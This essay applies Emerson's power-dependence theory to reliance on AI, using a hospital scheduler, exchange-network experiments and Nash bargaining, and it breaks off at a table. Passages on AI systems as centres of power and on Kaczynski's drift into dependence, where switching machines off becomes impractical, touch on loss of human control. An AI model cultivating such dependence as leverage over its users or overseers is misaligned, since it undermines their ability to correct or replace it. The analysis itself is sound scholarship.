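# Power-dependence theory and human reliance on AI as a source of leverage

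## What it means to depend on AI, and whom that could empower

Power-dependence theory, which comes from sociology, holds that one party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. Richard Emerson set out the theory in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) and meant it to cover lenders and home builders, children and their playmates, and nations bound by treaties. Related ideas appear in Hegel's discussion of master and servant and in modern studies of bargaining and of departments inside companies. The theory now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because people, firms and governments are handing it a growing share of their work. If the theory is right, this should give power to whoever supplies the AI, or conceivably to the AI systems themselves.

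Suppose a hospital buys an AI service to schedule nurses' shifts and keep patients' records. In the first year, a staffing coordinator checks every rota, and the old software still works. The service does the job better than the coordinator, so when the coordinator retires, the hospital hires no replacement. It also lets the licence for the old software lapse. Five years later, the records exist only in the format used by the provider, the company that supplies access to the AI system, and nobody on the staff has ever built a rota for the whole hospital by hand. The provider then announces a much higher price, and the managers discover that they cannot run the wards without the service, although they still have the legal right to cancel it. Who, if anyone, has gained power over the hospital?

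*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a fictional nurse, a composite based on real nurses' experiences, who works a shift she had asked not to work because all week she could find nobody on staff able to override the AI scheduling system. She spends part of the night correcting AI-written chart summaries. Nurses at the American hospital company HCA have objected to a real scheduling tool called Timpani, and *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reports complaints of ignored shift preferences and staffing problems at several locations. A nurse's inability to get a shift changed is evidence that the schedule is rigid. To judge whether the hospital depends on the system, we need to know whether it could go back to making its own schedules.

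### Using, relying and depending

The hospital uses the service whenever it runs a rota through it, even if the coordinator discards the result, but relying on the service takes more. *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (Pettit, 2004) defines relying on others as acting on the belief that they will behave in a certain way, with confidence clearly above one half. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing relies on drivers to obey the rules of the road. Pettit sees little difference between this and relying on a bridge or a clock, so a hospital can rely on software too. He reserves "trust" for cases where I let you see that I am relying on you and expect this to give you an extra reason to prove reliable. A manager might trust the provider's staff in that sense, but the hospital is exposed to a price rise either way.

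In Emerson's definition, a party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants the goals that the other helps it reach, and falls with how easily it could reach them elsewhere. The drawbacks of going elsewhere count too, so an employee with other job offers close to home depends less on their current employer than one whose only other offers would mean a long commute.

Reliance and dependence can therefore each occur without the other. In the first year, the hospital relies on the service, since it staffs its wards according to the rota, but barely depends on the service, because the coordinator could take over next Monday. If the managers lose confidence in the record-keeping and have a doctor check every summary, they no longer rely on the service in Pettit's sense. But they depend on it as much as before if it holds the only copy of the patients' histories.

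For individuals, too, frequent use is a poor measure of dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, describes severe cases in which people turned to the AI in every major area of life, dismissed or avoided other help or had none to mention, and became distressed about message limits and lost conversations. Dependence is a matter of degree, though, because alternatives can shrink without disappearing. The study also examined 70 summaries of conversation clusters, covering 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe "reliance and dependency", and found that most of the users still had partial support from elsewhere.

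Stored information can increase dependence on an AI system even when no one uses the system more. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies Emerson's definition to the history that an AI system accumulates about a person. A person who cannot move that history to another provider loses it by leaving. The person also increasingly needs the system's memory, while the system can keep working without theirs. The paper's argument concerns personal relationships with AI, but it applies easily to a hospital, which would lose far more than a list of preferences.

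The legal right to cancel is therefore worth less than it looks. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) include human dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be enough to control an AI system. They also caution that delegating decisions does not by itself permanently end human influence, because people may keep real decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The hospital kept its decision rights but lost its ability to replace the system.

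### Power as a relation, and as something unused

People often talk about power as something that some have a lot of and others lack. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) calls this "power to", the ability to get things done, and contrasts it with "power over", a relation between two parties. Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things that he would not otherwise do. The scheduling service increases the hospital's power to, since the hospital now fills its shifts with fewer planners, but it may also leave the hospital more exposed to the provider's power over it. I suspect buyers miss this second effect partly because every internal report on the project shows a gain.

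Emerson is stricter and treats power only as a property of a relation. On this view, saying that someone has power is meaningless without saying over whom, because the same person may dominate one neighbour and give way to another. An AI provider might be able to dictate terms to a small hospital but have to accept whatever terms a national health service offers.

Emerson defines one party's power over another as the amount of the second party's resistance that the first could overcome, and holds that this equals the second party's dependence on the first. Power in this sense is a potential that shows only when someone makes a demand the other party would rather refuse. A provider that never raises its price may hold as much power over the hospital as one that raises it every year. In what follows, leverage means the power that comes from being able to withhold what another party depends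 on, or from being expected to stop supplying it.

Defining power this way lets anyone assert that an unused power exists, and the assertion is hard to refute. Emerson accepts that any practical measure of power must refer to how demands change people's conduct. Before anyone has made a demand, the best available evidence is indirect: how much it would cost the hospital to switch, how long that would take, and what would happen to patients in the meantime.

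The provider may have planned from the start to make leaving difficult, or its engineers may only have wanted to build a good scheduler, but the hospital's alternatives are equally bad either way. One of Emerson's own illustrations shows that an advantage can exist before the person who holds it knows about it. A young man is dating a woman who depends on him more than he does on her, and he "discovers" his advantage and only then starts to explore how far it goes. Intent does affect what happens next, including whether anyone makes a demand and whether others should blame them for it. It can also affect the dependence itself, since a provider that wants leverage has a reason to keep the alternatives few. But an assurance that nobody is seeking power over the hospital is about conduct, and even if true, it doesn't make the hospital less dependent.

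Lazar's epigraph is a 1926 remark by the philosopher John Dewey that a tool could work like a master "not because it has a will but because man has not". The remark leaves open whether anybody else gains when it does.

### Who could hold the leverage

The hospital's dependence most obviously empowers the provider, which can raise the price, change what the service does, or cut the hospital off. The provider's power over the hospital depends partly on how much it needs the hospital in return, and a company with thousands of customers can usually do without any one of them.

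The provider is under the legal authority of a state, which might forbid it to serve certain customers or order it to hand over records. If the provider is based abroad, the hospital also depends on the restraint of a foreign government with which it has no contract. The provider and the state are both controllers, meaning that each can decide whether and how others may use the AI system, and they may want different things.

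Some leverage may stay within the hospital. If only two administrators understand the scheduler's settings, their colleagues depend on them, and so do the managers nominally in charge of them. Wells and Park's nurse looked for such a person and found no one. Her case also shows that a hospital includes several parties. A scheduling tool can strengthen managers in their dealings with nurses while weakening the same managers in their dealings with the provider.

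The AI system itself is the most disputed candidate. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that certain advanced systems have become centers of power in their own right and should count as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their claim is about how the systems function and doesn't imply that they are persons or conscious. Lazar thinks the answer depends on the system. Software that applies rules somebody programmed into it may be only a tool, in which case the nurses are really subject to the people who installed it. If the system's behaviour comes from its own learning, and it runs too fast and at too large a scale for its designers or deployers to control effectively, then perhaps the system itself exercises power. Lazar considers conversational systems such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems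 that exercise power over their users.

These arguments mostly concern influence over what people know, what they receive and which options they have. Leverage is narrower because it requires that someone could withhold what people depend on, or that others expect the supply to stop. An AI scheduler that produces the rota regardless of what anyone does might shape every nurse's week but have no leverage.

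Dependence on AI may also give nobody power. Farmers depend on rain, but no one gains power over them unless someone can divert the river it feeds. Similarly, suppose a hospital ran its AI software on its own computers, with no outside supplier and no one able to interfere. A breakdown could still close its wards, but the hospital's dependence wouldn't give anyone else leverage over it.

### Two early warnings

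Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the chatbot Eliza in the 1960s, described the hospital's predicament in general terms in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in a passage quoted in *Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008). He argued that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once it is so enmeshed in the structure's parts that removing it would fatally damage the whole. He admitted that this was "virtually a tautology", but thought it worth stating as a reminder that bringing computers into a complex activity may be irreversible.

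Weizenbaum also wrote that postwar society could have survived without the computer, but that government, business and industry embraced it so uncritically that it became essential to the form of society it had helped to shape. A hospital could come to depend on AI in the same way. After five years with an AI scheduler, it may have thinner staffing and shift patterns too complicated to manage without one. Rehiring the retired coordinator would then not be enough, because the coordinator knew how to run the hospital as it was before those changes.

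Kevin Kelly, an editor at the magazine *Wired*, answered by copying out Weizenbaum's passage with "printing" in place of "computer", and it reads just as well. Kelly concluded that being indispensable and irreversible is no reason by itself to worry about a technology, and that printing and literacy had left people better off. I think this objection to Weizenbaum's gloom is largely right, and it also helps with the question of power. A town with ten printers can depend on printing without depending on any one of them. The hospital has a problem because it depends on a particular provider. Whether AI in general resembles printing in this respect will depend on how many suppliers there are and the cost of switching between them.

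The other warning is a passage from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published the manifesto jointly, under duress, in 1995. Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, describes in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) how he came across the passage in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where readers learn the author's name only after turning the page. One of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and he called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. But he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt he had to confront it, since calling its author a Luddite did not answer the argument.

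Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people can. People might then let the machines make all their own decisions, or they might keep control. In the first case, he writes, humanity could "drift into a position of such dependence" that refusing the machines' decisions would no longer be a practical option. This could happen without anyone deliberately handing over power or any machine seizing it. People would delegate more decisions because machines make them with better results, until the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make. Switching the machines off at that stage "would amount to suicide", and Kaczynski concludes that the machines would be in effective control.

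Kaczynski's conclusion requires more than dependence. A city cannot safely switch off its water supply, yet the pipes do not govern the city. His argument also requires that machines already make the decisions and that people can no longer make them intelligently. But it requires less machine ability than he assumes. The hospital's scheduler is no better than a person at surgery or at comforting a patient, and the hospital still came to depend on it because someone retired and a licence lapsed.

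In Kaczynski's second case, a tiny human elite keeps control of the machines. The rest of humanity has lost its leverage over the elite, because the elite no longer needs its work. Being needed less is a different problem from depending on a machine, although the two could easily happen together.

The two cases differ in who gains power, but in neither does anyone start out seeking it. They raise two questions for the hospital and for much larger institutions. Does dependence create leverage even when nobody intends it? If so, does that leverage belong to the AI system, the provider, the state, or the few people who still know how to run things?

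## Emerson's theory of power and dependence

Emerson's general theory of power starts from what two "actors", each a person or a group, want from each other. In the 1950s, sociologists who studied power in a town often identified its powerful people, ranked them, and called the ranking a power structure. Emerson thought this was a mistake because X can dominate Y, and Y can dominate Z, while Z dominates X, and no ranking fits that pattern. He therefore left wealth, skill and personality out of his theory, since a trait that matters in one relation may be irrelevant in the next.

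### A pair of equations

In Emerson's theory, A's dependence on B (Dab) has two components, motivational investment (how much A wants what B supplies) and availability (how easily A could get it elsewhere). What B supplies can include rewards that A enjoys without consciously seeking them. In any relation, A's power over B (Pab) equals B's dependence on A (Pab = Dba), and B's power over A equals A's dependence on B (Pba = Dab).

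The power can extend beyond the matter that created the dependence. A man who depends on a friend for love and respect might, at the friend's urging, join in a crime he would normally refuse to commit.

In Emerson's theory, A's power over B rises with B's dependence on A. Dependence falls as alternatives increase, which is the theory's only inverse relation. The theory is sometimes summarised as "power is the inverse of dependence", which is misleading. This summary probably comes from thinking about A's own dependence, which gives B power over A and so lowers A's power relative to B's, but does not reduce A's power over B. Lawler (1992), in *Power Processes in Bargaining*, gives the example of two nations that gradually become each other's only suppliers of valued commodities, so that each gains power over the other but neither gains an advantage.

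### Why equal dependence does not cancel power

Emerson defines A's power advantage as Pab minus Pba, and the cohesion of a relation as the average of the two dependences. If two parties each depend on the other by 2 units, the advantage is zero and the cohesion is 2. If the dependence is 9 units each way, the advantage is still zero, but each can get the other to do things that neither would do in the weaker relation. Emerson contrasts two casual friends with Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, the Chicago students who murdered a boy together in 1924. In a pair like Leopold and Loeb, each can exert profound control over the other without either being dominant.

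The sociologist Peter Blau disagreed, holding that mutual influence of equal strength indicates a lack of power. *Power and Social Exchange* (Baldwin, 1978) offers nuclear deterrence between the United States and the Soviet Union as a counterexample. Each side restrained the other, and it would be odd to call that an absence of power. Blau's usage also fails to distinguish two parties who influence each other equally from two who have nothing to do with each other.

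The level of mutual dependence affects what people do, even when neither side has an advantage. Lawler reviews laboratory experiments in which pairs bargained over a single issue and each side could turn to another opponent. When both sides expected a poor deal elsewhere, usually more than half of the pairs reached agreement (75% and 63% in the results he cites). When both expected a good deal elsewhere, only 13% and 19% did. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) also found that mutual dependence needs to be distinguished from power imbalance. In their study of mergers and acquisitions among American public companies from 1985 to 2000, mutual dependence between industries was a key driver of mergers, while a power imbalance was an obstacle to them.

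### Three children and nobody's plan

Emerson's main illustration begins with two children, A and B, who equally enjoy playing together and have no other playmates. They take turns, and neither dominates. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B.

A now has someone else to play with and depends less on B. B is alone more often and begins to feel a greater need for A. A hears "yes" more often when proposing a game. Each child's self-image adjusts to the new pattern and helps maintain it. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B "without any of these parties necessarily 'understanding' what is going on".

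After C arrives, B depends on A as much as before, so A's power over B has not grown, but B has lost power over A. Suppose that each child's dependence on the other was 5 and that C's arrival lowers A's dependence on B to 2. A's power over B stays at 5, B's power over A falls from 5 to 2, and A gains an advantage of 3. The cohesion of the friendship falls from 5 to 3.5. C, who knows only A, is in the same weak position as B.

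This is a thought experiment, but Cook and Emerson (1978) later found in laboratory networks that people's power depended on their position even when they didn't know what that position was or how much power it gave them.

### Making compliance hurt less

Having an advantage encourages its holder to use it. The young man who discovered that his girlfriend depended on him more than he did on her then made sexual advances, which conflicted with her strict upbringing. Emerson considers two ways she could relieve the strain. She might revise her moral values so that giving in no longer troubles her, or lose interest in dating and turn to a career.

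When a woman changes her moral values so that a demand from the man she is dating becomes less painful to meet, Emerson calls the change cost reduction. She remains as dependent as before, so the man can make another demand. Giving up on dating, by contrast, reduces her dependence and therefore his power. Emerson finds cost reduction in many other settings, including factories that become more efficient, children who adopt their parents' rules as their own, and members of low castes who stop feeling the loss of their freedom. He also expects it in balanced relationships, where it tends to deepen the relationship.

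Cost reduction also makes power harder to see. A's power shows only when A makes a demand that B resists, and B has little reason to resist after adjusting their values. An observer who counted quarrels and refusals might conclude that A's power had disappeared. The observer would have to ask what B still wants from A and where else B could get it to find that power.

### Four ways to reduce an advantage

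If A is the stronger party, A's advantage shrinks when B's dependence falls or A's rises. Each party's dependence has two components, so exactly four kinds of change will do this. Emerson calls them balancing operations.

**Withdrawal** means B comes to want less of what A supplies. Child B, tired of A's demands, might lose interest in playing with others at all. Emerson expects withdrawal when circumstances block the other three operations.

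**Extending the network** gives B other sources. B and C both want more company, so they are ready to make friends with new children or with each other. If they befriend each other, all three children have two playmates and nobody has an advantage. Adding new children to the end of the chain balances some of the friendships but not the network as a whole. Similarly, home builders who all borrow from one lender are ready to welcome a second. Emerson also mentions Hopi families, in which a child depends on many "mothers" instead of one.

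**Giving status** makes A want more of what B supplies. Prestige works well because many people value it highly and it is easy to give, though money can also work.

**Forming a coalition** takes away A's alternatives. If B and C agree to deal with A as a single actor, A can no longer respond to B's refusal by playing with C. A coalition increases the power that B and C have over A, whereas a friendship between B and C reduces A's power by giving each of them an alternative to A. Marx's call to the workers of the world was a call for such a coalition.

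Emerson thinks coalition formation underlies both group norms and authority. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean used sanctions to make the professor polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. The dean's authority is therefore power that a coalition both supports and limits.

Emerson calls unbalanced relations unstable, but he doesn't claim to know which of the four balancing operations will follow in a given case, and there is good reason to doubt that balance will follow at all. According to the encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Power*, other exchange theorists have tended to reject the assumption that it will, and Blau treated the same operations as ways for the stronger party to keep or increase its power. *Power Dynamics in Negotiation* (Kim, Pinkley and Fragale, 2005) lists the four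 operations as tactics for negotiators, and a strong negotiator could use them too, for instance by making the other side's alternatives worse. A powerful party may also form a coalition with some of the weak against the rest, which another encyclopedia entry, *Social Exchange Theory*, calls divide and conquer. The four operations follow from Emerson's definitions, but the tendency towards balance is a separate and much weaker empirical claim.

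### Who gets status in a group of five

Emerson uses made-up numbers to describe a group with five members, A to E. He assumes that all five initially want membership equally and that the members this group values most are also welcome in other groups. The most valued members therefore depend on the group least.

The group depends on member A by 5 units, while A depends on the group by only 1. This gives the group a power disadvantage of 4, and A is the member most likely to leave. The group responds by giving A status, which A would lose by leaving. This raises A's dependence to 5 and eliminates the disadvantage.

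E is in the opposite position. The group's dependence on E is 1, and E's dependence on the group is 5, so the group has an advantage of 4. The group has no reason to give E status, and E eventually loses interest, so E's dependence falls to 1 and this relation is balanced as well.

Both outcomes count as "balance", but they are very different. Cohesion between A and the group has risen from 3 to 5, while cohesion between E and the group has fallen from 3 to 1. A is now a prized member whom the group can also influence, and E is barely a member. Emerson expects groups to reach this final stage only if few people join or leave. If newcomers keep arriving at the bottom, members there will still be striving for status.

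Emerson suspects that scarcity explains much of what groups value. A baseball team may prize its pitcher above its centre fielder because the pitcher contributes more, or because good pitchers are harder to find. Emerson treats scarcity as the deciding factor over time, and admits in a footnote that this makes the two ingredients of a group's dependence hard to separate. If past scarcity has shaped what the group now considers important, then how much it wants something already partly reflects how hard that thing is to replace.

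### Two experiments in six lines

Emerson ends by listing six results from two experiments that he says tested parts of the theory. He gives no procedures, participant numbers or effect sizes. Two of the results, which use conformity as the measure of the group's power over a member, match what the equations predict. People conformed more when they cared more about the group, and less when other groups accepted them.

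In groups with turnover, conformity was high among both the highest- and lowest-status members. This fits the five-person example at the stage when A and B have received status but D and E have not yet withdrawn, and the dependence of A through E is 5, 4, 3, 4, 5.

Emerson also reports that highly valued members conformed strongly only if other groups valued them too. His equations alone imply the opposite, because a member with nowhere else to go depends more on the group and so should conform more. He attributes the result to the special status that groups give to members who might leave. That may be right, but he reports the result in only one line, which is too little to check the explanation.

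In the remaining two results, the weak formed coalitions to control the strong, and the less dependent member of a coalition received the greatest rewards. Emerson labels the first of these an example of giving status, though by his own definitions it is coalition formation. The six results are encouraging, but they are reported in too little detail to be strong evidence. Later researchers tested the theory far more thoroughly, in networks of people trading with each other.

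### Is the equation a definition or a hypothesis?

Emerson calls Pab = Dba a "premise". In his 1962 paper, he defines power in terms of resistance and dependence in terms of wants and alternatives, so the equation could be false. For example, a very dependent person might refuse a demand out of pride and bear the consequences. If we always concluded from such a refusal that the person wasn't so dependent after all, the theory would be impossible to refute.

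Later definitions make the problem worse. Lawler quotes Emerson's 1972 definition of power as the "potential cost" that one party can induce on another. *A More Integrated Exchange Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, defines power similarly and dependence as the potential cost that an actor is willing to accept in a relationship. The most that A can get B to accept is the same quantity as the most that B will accept, so these definitions make the equation true whatever happens.

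TheorizeIt's reference page *Social exchange theory* reports a more useful definition that Emerson and Karen Cook offered in 1974. They defined A's power over B as A's ability to lower the ratio of what A gives to what B gives in return. A researcher can observe the terms of an exchange without knowing the parties' wants or alternatives, and then check whether dependence predicts those terms.

Dependence is harder to measure separately from power in a workplace than in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides what alternatives people have. For *The Construct Validation of the Measurement of Individual Power in Organizations*, Rubin (1990) sent questionnaires that measured the two separately to 1,200 randomly selected pairs of employees in a large organization. The results generally supported most of the relationships she expected, but her measures of authority overlapped with both power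 and dependence. Someone who says they depend on their supervisor may partly be reporting the supervisor's authority.

Lawler addresses such difficulties by distinguishing the capability to affect another party, the use of that capability, and the influence that results. He objects to theories that equate power with actual influence because they rule out by definition the interesting questions of when people use their power, which tactics they choose, when those tactics work, and whether a capability could have effects without anyone using it.

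If dependence simply is the capability, as this reply implies, the equation is a definition rather than a hypothesis. The hypothesis is now that dependence, measured beforehand, predicts who gets their way and on what terms. That seems the better claim to test, and it could turn out to be false. *Interpersonal Power* reports that people with an advantage consistently use less of it than they could, partly because they are committed to the other person or care about fairness. This restraint is compatible with Emerson's definition of power as a potential, but it means that predictions based on dependence alone will often overestimate how badly the weaker party does.

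### What the missing formula costs

Emerson writes that dependence is "directly proportional" to motivational investment and "inversely proportional" to availability, but he adds that he is specifying only the direction of each effect and that how the two combine is an empirical question. Kim and colleagues argue that this severely limits what the theory can predict. They also criticise a later proposal by Samuel Bacharach and Lawler to divide the value of the relationship by the value of the best alternative.

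Suppose a deal with B is worth 110 to A, whose best alternative is worth 100. The same deal is worth 220 to B, whose best alternative is worth 200. The deal is worth 1.1 times the best alternative for each negotiator, so the two should have equal power. Kim and colleagues take this to imply an equal split of the 330 total, or 165 each. B would refuse because B's alternative is worth 200, and the deal would collapse even though it offers 30 more than the two alternatives combined.

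One proposed measure adds a negotiator's own alternative to whatever that negotiator offers the other side beyond the other side's alternative. A gets 100 plus 20, or 120. B gets 200 plus 10, or 210, which is almost 64% of the combined total.

Dependence could also be measured as just the difference between the deal and the alternative. B then depends on A by 20 and A depends on B by only 10, so A has the advantage. The same four numbers can therefore be read as equal power, an advantage for B or an advantage for A. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Kim and colleagues define potential power as the capacity to obtain benefits from an agreement, and B does take home more. But B gains only 10 over walking away, while A gains 20. Emerson was asking about power over another party, so the simple difference seems closer to what he meant. His defenders could also point out that he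 never said equal power leads to an equal split.

Cook and Toshio Yamagishi later supplied an exact rule for exchange networks. Bonacich (2011) explains in *The Power-Dependence Solution to Five Exchange Networks* that the rule assumes both members of every exchange have equally good alternatives outside that exchange.

Without such a rule, Emerson's theory gives a clear answer when only one ingredient changes, as when C moves into the neighbourhood, but not when two ingredients change with opposite effects on dependence. If a hospital comes to value its scheduling service more while a rival service enters the market, its managers cannot tell from the theory alone whether the hospital has become more or less dependent on its current service.

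### Power that is not an exchange

Baldwin raises another difficulty with comparing two parties' power. He is criticizing Blau and another exchange theorist, George Homans, but the point also applies to Emerson's subtraction. If A can get B to play the piano and B can get A to rake the yard, it is unclear which of them has more power. Prices settle such questions in a market, but influence in general has no equivalent of money. Baldwin therefore insists on specifying what each party can get the other to do. Emerson avoids the problem in his five-member group because he invented the numbers. Outside a laboratory, it is usually safer to say that an advantage has grown or shrunk than to say how large it is.

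Baldwin is nonetheless fairly sympathetic to exchange models. A customer who wants a loaf of bread could threaten the shopkeeper, beg, or pay the marked price, and each is an attempt to get the shopkeeper to do something. He also doubts that it helps to describe power as making people act against their will, since few people can say whether they are willing to do a job before they know the pay. He thinks that treating power as exchange draws attention to rewards, to what people give up to exercise power, and to what the weaker party does in return. But he leaves the disadvantages largely unexamined, and suspects that weighing them fully would not settle the matter.

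He does accept that some power is hard to describe as exchange. If A secretly turns up the heating, B may take off a sweater and never suspect that anyone else was involved. Emerson's account doesn't fit this case well either, because A makes no demand and B offers no resistance.

Threats fit the theory less clearly. Emerson believed that his broad notion of dependence covered most forms of power, including the power to punish, and a robber's victim does depend on the robber to stay alive. Lawler prefers to distinguish withholding a benefit from inflicting damage, partly because research suggests that they affect bargaining differently. A provider that stops scheduling a hospital's shifts withholds a benefit. If it also destroys the hospital's own copies of its records, it inflicts damage that finding another scheduler would not undo.

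## How unequal dependence produces unequal outcomes

Experimenters can test whether dependence predicts who gets the better terms by giving people different alternatives and watching them trade. Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016) describe the usual set-up in *Social Exchange Networks*. Each participant gets a random position in a network, which determines whom they can deal with, and keeps it throughout. Any two possible partners have a fixed number of points to divide, and they trade offers until they agree or run out of time. If they don't agree, neither gets anything. Most of these experiments allow each person only one deal per round, so anyone who makes a deal shuts out their other possible partners.

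### An advantage that nobody knew about

In an early experiment by Cook and Emerson (1978), each person in a four-person network could deal with any of the other three, so nobody could spot an advantage by counting partners. Every deal was worth the same in the balanced networks, but in the unbalanced ones, deals with one central participant were worth more than deals among the others.

Suppose a central participant can deal with only one of three other people per round. That deal has 20 points to divide, while a deal between two of the others has only 6. Two of the others who split 6 points evenly get 3 each, so either would do better to accept 4 of the 20 points from the central participant, who would keep 16.

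At first the participants didn't know what the others were earning. In the balanced networks, the gap between the central position and the rest shrank to a very low level over time, but in the unbalanced networks it persisted. The people in the central position wanted points, but they didn't need to know that they had an advantage or to want power over anyone.

The usual explanation is that people who keep getting deals ask for more the next time, and people who get left out ask for less. *Actors' responses to outcomes in exchange networks* tested this with data from five networks and found that people generally behave this way. However, the two responses differ in strength and vary with experience and the type of network.

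When Cook and Emerson then told the participants about the inequality, those in the strong position began to demand less, and those in weak positions began to demand more. The network hadn't changed, so the strong still had the power to get better terms, but they used less of it. But Cook and Hegtvedt (1986) found that disadvantaged participants judged unequal profits to be more unfair than advantaged participants did.

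People also used less power when they kept returning to the same partner, because a strong participant who does this ignores the alternatives that made them strong. Peter Kollock (1994) found that such loyalty grows when people can't judge what they are buying. In one version of his experiment, participants learned the true value of the goods only after negotiating, and they often turned down more profitable deals to stay with partners who had proved honest. A hospital that can't judge rival software before buying it has a similar reason to stay with its provider. Since the hospital is the weaker party, its loyalty doesn't reduce the provider's advantage.

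The quality of the alternatives matters as well as their number. *The value of exchange* (Molm, Peterson and Takahashi, 2001) found that a person's power over a partner rises with the value of what that person can get from others, and that this effect is about as strong as that of having more partners available. A hospital therefore gains little leverage from a rival scheduler that works poorly.

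### Why the most central position is not always the strongest

In *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks*, Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and colleagues (1983) tested whether the person in the middle of a network has the most power. They used a network of five people, here called Ann, Ben, Cat, Dan and Eve, whose main links form a chain in that order. Cat, in the middle, has two possible partners, Ben and Dan, and the shortest average distance to everyone else.

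Each person can make only one deal per round, and every deal along the chain includes either Ben or Dan, so at most two deals can happen. At least one of Ann, Cat and Eve therefore ends each round without one. Ben can refuse Cat's offer and turn to Ann, who has nobody else to deal with. Dan can do the same with Eve. Cat has to compete with people who will accept very little, and this makes her nearly as weak as they are.

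The experimenters restricted what participants knew, so that a preference for equal shares would have less effect on the bargaining. People in Ben's and Dan's positions came to earn more than the person in the middle because their partners had no better alternatives. Similarly, a hospital will gain little from talking to three AI companies if all three are short of computing capacity and have other customers waiting.

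Weak participants do better if they can act together. Cook and Gillmore (1984) let two weak participants form a coalition against a stronger one. The weak participants tended to do so, and more often when the imbalance was greater. The coalition and the strong participant then divided the profits almost equally, which is broadly consistent with Emerson's account of coalitions.

Power-dependence theory predicts exact earnings less well. When David Willer and Pamela Emanuelson (2008) compared ten theories of exchange networks, the version with Cook and Yamagishi's exact rule came ninth. Willer had helped develop the model that came first, but Neuhofer and colleagues report that Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt, who had a competing theory, used the same data and also found that this model did best. The competing theories all predict that differences in position produce differences in earnings,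 but they differ on the mechanism and the size of the effect.

### People rarely use the power to punish

These experiments mostly concern power that comes from withholding a benefit. The sociologist Linda Molm spent ten years studying what happens when people can also inflict damage. Her participants could both reward and punish their partners, and they acted separately instead of negotiating. Her first five experiments, which she describes in *The early research*, compared equivalent networks of reward power and punishment power.

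Emerson assumed that people with a power advantage would use it. Molm (1997) reports in *The structural determination of power use* that this holds only for rewards, and that people in every position rarely punished. In *Dependence and risk*, she adds that even those with a strong incentive to punish very rarely did so, and that punishment always declined before it could influence the partner.

Her explanation is that someone with better partners can use reward power without trying to. They spend more time on those partners, and the neglected partner loses out as a side effect. Punishment, by contrast, requires someone to deliberately hurt a partner for failing to provide a reward, and to do so consistently enough for the partner to see the connection. The punisher also risks retaliation and the loss of whatever the partner was still giving them.

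Punishment power can be as effective as reward power, though. The two had equivalent effects when Molm changed the conditions so that people with an advantage in either kind used it. Removing the risk of retaliation also made people punish more and made coercive power more effective. Under ordinary conditions, she writes in *The effects of coercion*, fear of loss, dependence on the partner and norms of fairness discouraged people from punishing.

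An AI provider's sales team that charges each hospital whatever it will accept could take the most from the most dependent hospitals, even if nobody at the company ever thinks about power. Deleting a hospital's records to punish it, by contrast, would require a decision. Molm's results suggest that such pricing is much more likely than punishment, but they give less reason to expect restraint when the weaker party can't retaliate.

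The way people exchange things also affects how much they use their power. In *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (1999) found that people used less power on average when they did each other favours with no agreed return than when they negotiated binding deals, which is the form software contracts take.

### A hospital contract worth 100

Bargaining theory gives a simple way to calculate how much a party might lose from a change in dependence. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash started from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets without an agreement. He then required that a reasonable settlement treat parties in identical positions alike and that no alternative be better for both. The settlement also shouldn't depend on the scale used to measure each party's benefits, or change when unchosen options disappear.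 Only the rule of maximising the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point meets all of these conditions.

Suppose a contract between a hospital and an AI supplier creates a total value of 100 per year. Without a contract, the supplier gets 0 and the hospital, which still has its own planners, gets 60. If the hospital's share is *h*, the Nash solution maximises

(*h* − 60) × (100 − *h*).

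The two factors always add up to 40, the surplus the contract creates over the fallbacks. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so each party gains 20. The hospital gets 80 and the supplier gets 20.

The hospital then lets its planners go, and its fallback drops to 10. The contract still creates 100, so the surplus is now 90. Splitting it equally gives the supplier 45 and the hospital 10 + 45 = 55. If the service costs the supplier nothing to provide, its price has risen from 20 to 45, though the supplier has not improved the service, made a threat or done anything else.

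If dependence is the value of the deal minus the value of the fallback, the hospital's dependence on the supplier is now 70 at the old price (80 minus 10), while the supplier's dependence on the hospital is 20. When the price rises by 25, both figures become 45. The relation is balanced again only because the hospital is paying more, so balance in this sense does not protect the weaker party.

An even split also depends on the two sides being equally afraid of failing to agree. A hospital that might have to close wards may accept worse terms to avoid that risk, while a supplier with a thousand other customers can hold out. The hospital might then get less than 55.

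### When a fallback is only a way out

Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky argued in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986) that economists should not treat every fallback as a disagreement point. A party's payoff during a dispute is different from its outside option, which is what it can get by leaving the negotiation for good.

Suppose the hospital and the supplier take turns making offers, lose equally from delay, and get nothing until they agree. If offers follow each other quickly, they will settle at about 50 each. If the hospital could get 10 elsewhere, threatening to leave would not help, because the supplier knows the hospital would get 40 less by leaving. If the hospital could get 60 elsewhere, it would leave rather than accept 50, so the supplier has to offer 60, but no more, since 60 is enough to make the hospital stay.

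On this view, an outside option sets a minimum and otherwise has no effect. The two predictions for the hospital and the supplier are:

| Hospital's fallback | Even split of the surplus | Fallback as an outside option |
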